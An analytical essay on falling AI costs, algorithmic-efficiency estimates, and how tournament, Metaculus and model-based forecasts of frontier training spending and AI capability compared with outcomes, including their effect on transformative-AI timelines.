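Roodman looked for the cheapest way, at various dates, to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They put the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004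 a question. The price of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, by 75× a year, and the decline slows to 4.7× a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

Other measures of price fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the listed prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. Without the adjustment, they fell by about 10% a year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu tracks listed prices across the market, while Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which few buyers always switch to. Listed prices can also mislead. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models in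 pairs and found that the one with the lower listed price cost more to use in 32% of cases.

Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly rate of price change by 0.49 log points, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

A fixed dollar threshold for an AI milestone soon goes out of date. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 decides a milestone requires a $100 billion training run. If chips improve 1.49× a year and training methods 3×, the same result costs about $1.1 billion in 2029. If methods improve 10× a year, it costs about $30 million. A forecaster still waiting for a $100 billion run could miss the milestone. Cotra's model avoids this by stating the requirement in FLOP and letting it fall each year.

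Existing capabilities also spread well beyond the biggest spenders. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A high training cost therefore helps predict who can reach a capability first, but is of little use for predicting who will have it a year later.

### Whether better algorithms need bigger budgets

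The $1.1 billion and $30 million figures above rest on the assumption that methods improve at the same rate regardless of how budgets change. Early studies of algorithmic efficiency made a similar assumption. The best known, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, compared hundreds of language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling about every eight months. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Whitfill argued in 2025 that the true gain might be about a tenth of that. Newer models use both better methods and more compute, so a statistical study can easily attribute gains from compute to better methods.

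*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured capability by models' scores on many benchmarks instead of by how well they predict text. Its estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 4× to 8×, depending on the definition of progress and the Llama family used to relate compute to capability. The intervals are wide, and some extend down to no gain. The paper assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale and says there was not enough data to test this.

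*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested it with experiments and found a large difference. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, its measurements and estimates imply a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the discovery that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion accounts for another factor of 3.7. For a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over about a decade could be as little as 20×, or 1.3× a year. A developer whose budget never grew would therefore have seen much slower progress from the same inventions.

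Even the rate of progress at the frontier depends on the baseline used for comparison. The paper considers a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The models are the same in both comparisons, and each year's apparent progress comes from training them on more compute.

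These results link algorithms to spending through the value of existing methods, which rises with compute. The slowdown model links them through experiments, because researchers need compute to find new methods. If either link holds, spending and software are not independent inputs, and dividing progress between them understates spending's contribution.

Scale dependence is plausible but not settled. Better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and the experiments cover only methods up to 2023, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning works better on larger models.

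### Two rising lines

Some of the disagreement comes from a basic statistical problem. If compute and the time horizon both grow exponentially, their logarithms are straight lines over time, and plotting one against the other gives another straight line:

*log Y = constant + (growth of Y / growth of C) × log C*

The correlation will be close to perfect whether compute causes capability, capability attracts money for compute, or something else drives both. For example, OpenAI's staff grew 1.6× a year, and a regression of the time horizon on staff would fit just as well as one on compute. It would imply that hiring 10% more people lengthens the tasks that AI can complete by 27%.

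More data of the same kind doesn't help much, because two steady trends provide only two growth rates, and a ratio can be calculated from any two growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant ε from two constant growth rates, and this inference depends on their theory being right.

Comparing models of different sizes within one family avoids the problem, because the models come out at about the same time and use the same methods. So although the Llama and Qwen test has only 30 data points, it is better evidence than the long trend for the claim that more training compute causes better performance. It can't show how much of the year-to-year improvement came from compute, because the methods don't change within a family.

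Forecasters can test whether compute drives capability by looking at departures from the trend. If it does, unusually fast growth in compute should come before unusually fast progress, and a slowdown in compute growth should lead to slower progress. Comparing yearly changes instead of levels removes the shared trend, but it leaves few observations and makes errors in the cost and compute estimates matter much more. Comparing developers would also help, especially if a chip shortage or an export rule slowed one of them for reasons unrelated to its research. The clearest departure so far came in September 2024, when capability growth sped up but the growth of training compute, as far as outsiders can tell, did not change.

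## How well people have forecast training spending

Timeline models need an estimate of future spending. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each question relevant to Cotra's model. Only five or six of those experts specialized in AI.

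### What the tournament predicted

The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Participants also gave a high estimate that they thought spending had a 5% chance of exceeding. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for both the forecast and the high estimate. Its 2050 figures follow from the growth rates that Hadshar reports.

| Superforecasters | 2024 | 2030 | 2050 |
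|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $35 million | about $100 million | about $300 million |
| High estimate | $70 million | $250 million | about $1 billion |

The central estimate doubles every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, or grows less than 9% a year. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the experts' range was 5.7% to 19.5%. Frontier training costs had been growing by about 140% a year since 2016. With Grok 4 in July 2025, spending passed the high estimate for 2030. If a billion-dollar training run has happened by now, which seems likely, spending has also reached the high estimate for 2050, 24 years early.

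Participants worked in teams and could revise their forecasts after hearing each other's arguments. On this question, the experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters'. The experts then lowered theirs, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. For the later years, at least, the experts' initial forecasts were more accurate than their revised ones.

### Why they expected so little

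According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' reasoning, forecasters with low estimates multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest factor. Those with high estimates started from what companies could spend or what past mega-projects had cost, and assumed that AI developers would quickly reach that level, which is close to Cotra's method.

Forecasters who predicted low spending argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that the earlier growth couldn't last much longer, and that big companies were cutting costs. Some expected a shortage of training data to keep language models small. Others thought recent spending had been partly about status.

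The point about stability was reasonable. On Epoch AI's current estimates, the record for the most expensive training run rose only from $4 million in December 2019 to $5 million in November 2022. But this record rises in jumps, so three flat years are weak evidence about the next three. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at a cost Epoch AI now estimates at $40 million. The superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was therefore already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022, though hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known.

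Forecasters could have seen at the time why two of the other arguments fail. One was that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. They would if developers wanted a fixed level of capability, but developers used the savings to train even larger models and also raised their budgets. The other was that training costs must have a limit because runs longer than a few months are unwise. Developers do seem to keep runs fairly short, but they can spend far more in the same time by using more chips.

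The arguments for higher spending have held up better. Some participants pointed to strong competition between well-funded developers and the money that would follow once AI created more value. A few noted that AI's effect on the economy might raise the limit on spending arbitrarily high.

### Scoring the forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, opened a similar question in June 2023. *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) asks about several years up to 2030, and one of them has resolved, at $178 million. That year must be 2023, because the result was already posted in December 2024, before 2024 had ended. The 17 forecasters' final median was $127.7 million, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from $60 million to $214 million.

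The $178 million figure appears to be based on cloud rental prices, although its exact source is unclear. The 2025 AI Index used rental prices to estimate that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, cost $192 million to train, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. Epoch AI's amortized estimate for the same model is $30 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than six, rather than the usual two, because Google gets its own chips cheaply.

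The next table compares the main forecasts with both kinds of cost. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. Cotra's $1 billion is in 2020 dollars, which is about $1.2 billion in the 2023 dollars that Epoch AI uses.

| Forecast | Amount | Amortized record | Ratio | Record at rental prices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, for 2023 | $128 million | $40 million | 3.2 | $192 million | 0.7 |
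| Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35 million | $50 million | 0.7 | $192 million | 0.2 |
| Tournament experts, for 2024 | $60 million | $50 million | 1.2 | $192 million | 0.3 |
| Cottier, for 2025 | $380 million | $500 million | 0.8 | $490 million | 0.8 |
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1.2 billion | $500 million | 2.4 | $490 million | 2.4 |

For 2023 and 2024, the forecasts' apparent accuracy depends more on how cost is defined than on the forecasts themselves. The Metaculus median was somewhat low if cost means the rental price and three times too high if it means the amortized cost. The question also opened three months after GPT-4's release, so users were mostly estimating past spending rather than forecasting.

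The superforecasters were off by less than a third when spending is measured by amortized cost, and by a factor of five when it is measured by rental prices. The rental-price comparison is probably fairer. They believed that recent runs had cost around $10 million, twice the highest amortized cost of any run at the time, so they seem to have been thinking in something closer to rental prices.

The forecasts were further off if GPT-4.5 counts. The tournament's question covered unreleased models, and Epoch AI includes GPT-4.5's training in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, even though the model came out in early 2025. At rental prices, that training run cost perhaps $390 million, which is 11 times the superforecasters' median forecast and more than six times the experts'. However, nobody outside OpenAI can be certain that the run finished by the end of 2024.

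Under both definitions, the 2025 figure is Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4. The accuracy of Cottier's $380 million forecast depends on when in the year it is checked. It was about a quarter too low after Grok 4 came out in July, but in January, when the published record was still Llama 3.1-405B's $50 million, it would have looked nearly eight times too high.

His plain trend line, by contrast, ended up too low. The naive extrapolation from Minerva in his 2023 study for Epoch AI gives about $55 million for the end of 2024. That is almost exactly right on the amortized definition and closer than the superforecasters came, though he published it after their tournament had closed. By July 2025, the record was $500 million, while the trend line gave about $100 million.

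Simple rules did well in the rest of the tournament too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Neither individual participants nor the group's median beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. They also didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, although that rule would have been terrible at forecasting training costs.

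Cotra's spending forecasts looked far too high at the end of 2021 but closer by 2025. Besides forecasting $1 billion for 2025, she thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. At the end of 2021, the most expensive published run had still cost $4 million. She was including secret models, which she guessed were two to eight times as large as public ones, but even eight times the published record is only $32 million. Four years later, her $1 billion forecast was too high by a factor of 2.4, and her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer.

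Her compute forecast was better than her spending forecast. Grok 4 took about as much compute as she had expected $1 billion to buy, because she had overestimated both the budget and the price of computation, and the two errors roughly cancelled. This was lucky for her timelines, since her model uses the budget and the price only to calculate the amount of compute.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach raised its interval for annual spending growth from 34%–91% to 146%–246%. Record spending on a training run grew about 200% a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, well inside the new interval and far above the old one. Since 2016 it has grown about 140% a year, just below the new interval.

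The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2030, but its scale stops at $1 billion, so it may be of little use for forecasting the years that matter most.

### What the errors did to timelines

Hadshar reran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' median forecasts. The median date by which somebody could afford the compute for transformative AI moved from 2050 to around 2090, and the biggest cause was slower growth in spending. The chance of this happening by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. Even with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs, the chance by 2050 was 32% and the median date was about 2065.

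*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with the mid-2023 version of Epoch AI's model. The median moves from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Growth in spending is again the largest factor, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending matters little here, because $35 million is not far from Epoch AI's $60 million.

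The earlier example of a model that needs 10³⁰ FLOP shows where the years come from. The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024, so their $35 million buys 2.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixteenth of Cotra's starting point. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years while spending doubles every 8.4, which together give:

*1 / (1/4.1 + 1/8.4) ≈ 2.75 years per doubling of training compute*

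Reaching 10³⁰ FLOP takes 15.3 doublings, or 42 years, so the date is 2067, compared with 2039 using Cotra's inputs. The following table replaces Cotra's inputs with the tournament's a few at a time.

| Inputs taken from the tournament | Date of a 10³⁰ FLOP run |
|---|---|
| None | 2039 |
| Price of compute (level and trend) | 2041 |
| Starting budget | 2045 |
| Growth in spending | 2047 |
| Starting budget and growth in spending | 2056 |
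| All of them | 2067 |

The pessimistic inputs compound each other, because a low starting point takes much longer to make up when compute grows slowly. A tenfold error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by about four years at Cotra's growth rates and nine at the tournament's. Replacing the superforecasters' starting point with Grok 4's actual compute, while keeping their slow growth from then on, moves the date from 2067 to 2056.

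Under these assumptions, the 2067 training run would cost about $1.1 billion, which Anthropic now spends on compute in about ten days. A developer that thought one purchase of that size would produce transformative AI would not wait 40 years for cheaper chips. This is a good reason to distrust any timeline in which spending stays low even as the payoff from spending more gets closer.

These dates don't account for improvements in algorithms. The superforecasters expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. If these rates continued, the example would give about 2040 for the tournament and 2034 or 2035 for Cotra, a much smaller gap. But the tournament asked only about progress up to 2030 on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Cotra expected faster progress on such narrow tasks than towards transformative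 AI, so extending the 1.6-year rate for decades is optimistic.

### Low forecasts of spending and of capability

The superforecasters also underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at four AI outcomes: models' scores on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

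The group with the lower spending forecast also had the lower capability forecasts. This compares only two groups, and they weren't quite the same for spending as for capabilities, because the $60 million median came from experts of all kinds.

Forecasts have continued to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

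Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked for AI results at the end of 2025, and the respondents' forecasts were more accurate than the tournament's. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were fairly close, and the only clear underestimate was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, by 20 percentage points. The respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead and could already see the large jump that OpenAI's o3 had made on FrontierMath, whereas the tournament's participants had to forecast across two or three years in which the trend itself changed.

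People who underestimated both AI and training spending may have made the two errors for the same reason. Someone who distrusts exponential trends, or thinks AI is overhyped, will give low forecasts for both even if neither forecast influences the other. The shared errors therefore don't prove that people underestimated AI because they underestimated spending.

The size of the errors also counts against it. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how the time horizon depends on training compute implies that spending $50 million instead of $35 million lengthens the horizon by only 17%. Even an elevenfold increase in spending, the size of the miss on GPT-4.5, would lengthen it only threefold, about as much as it was already growing each year. Todd gives a different reason for his own early misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast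 something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The superforecasters gave transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, a 3.75% chance by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35% by that date with the superforecasters' own inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. Most of their scepticism must therefore have come from something other than low spending forecasts, such as doubt that enough compute would produce transformative AI at all.

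Some forecasts missed in opposite directions on revenue and AI progress. Todd expected frontier AI revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high, but his forecast for FrontierMath scores was far too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, but Todd says AI has progressed only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

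A future tournament could separate the two kinds of error by asking participants what a model will score if its training costs $100 million and what it will score if its training costs $10 billion. Participants whose two answers barely differ think spending has little effect on capability, so a better spending forecast would not change their capability forecasts much.
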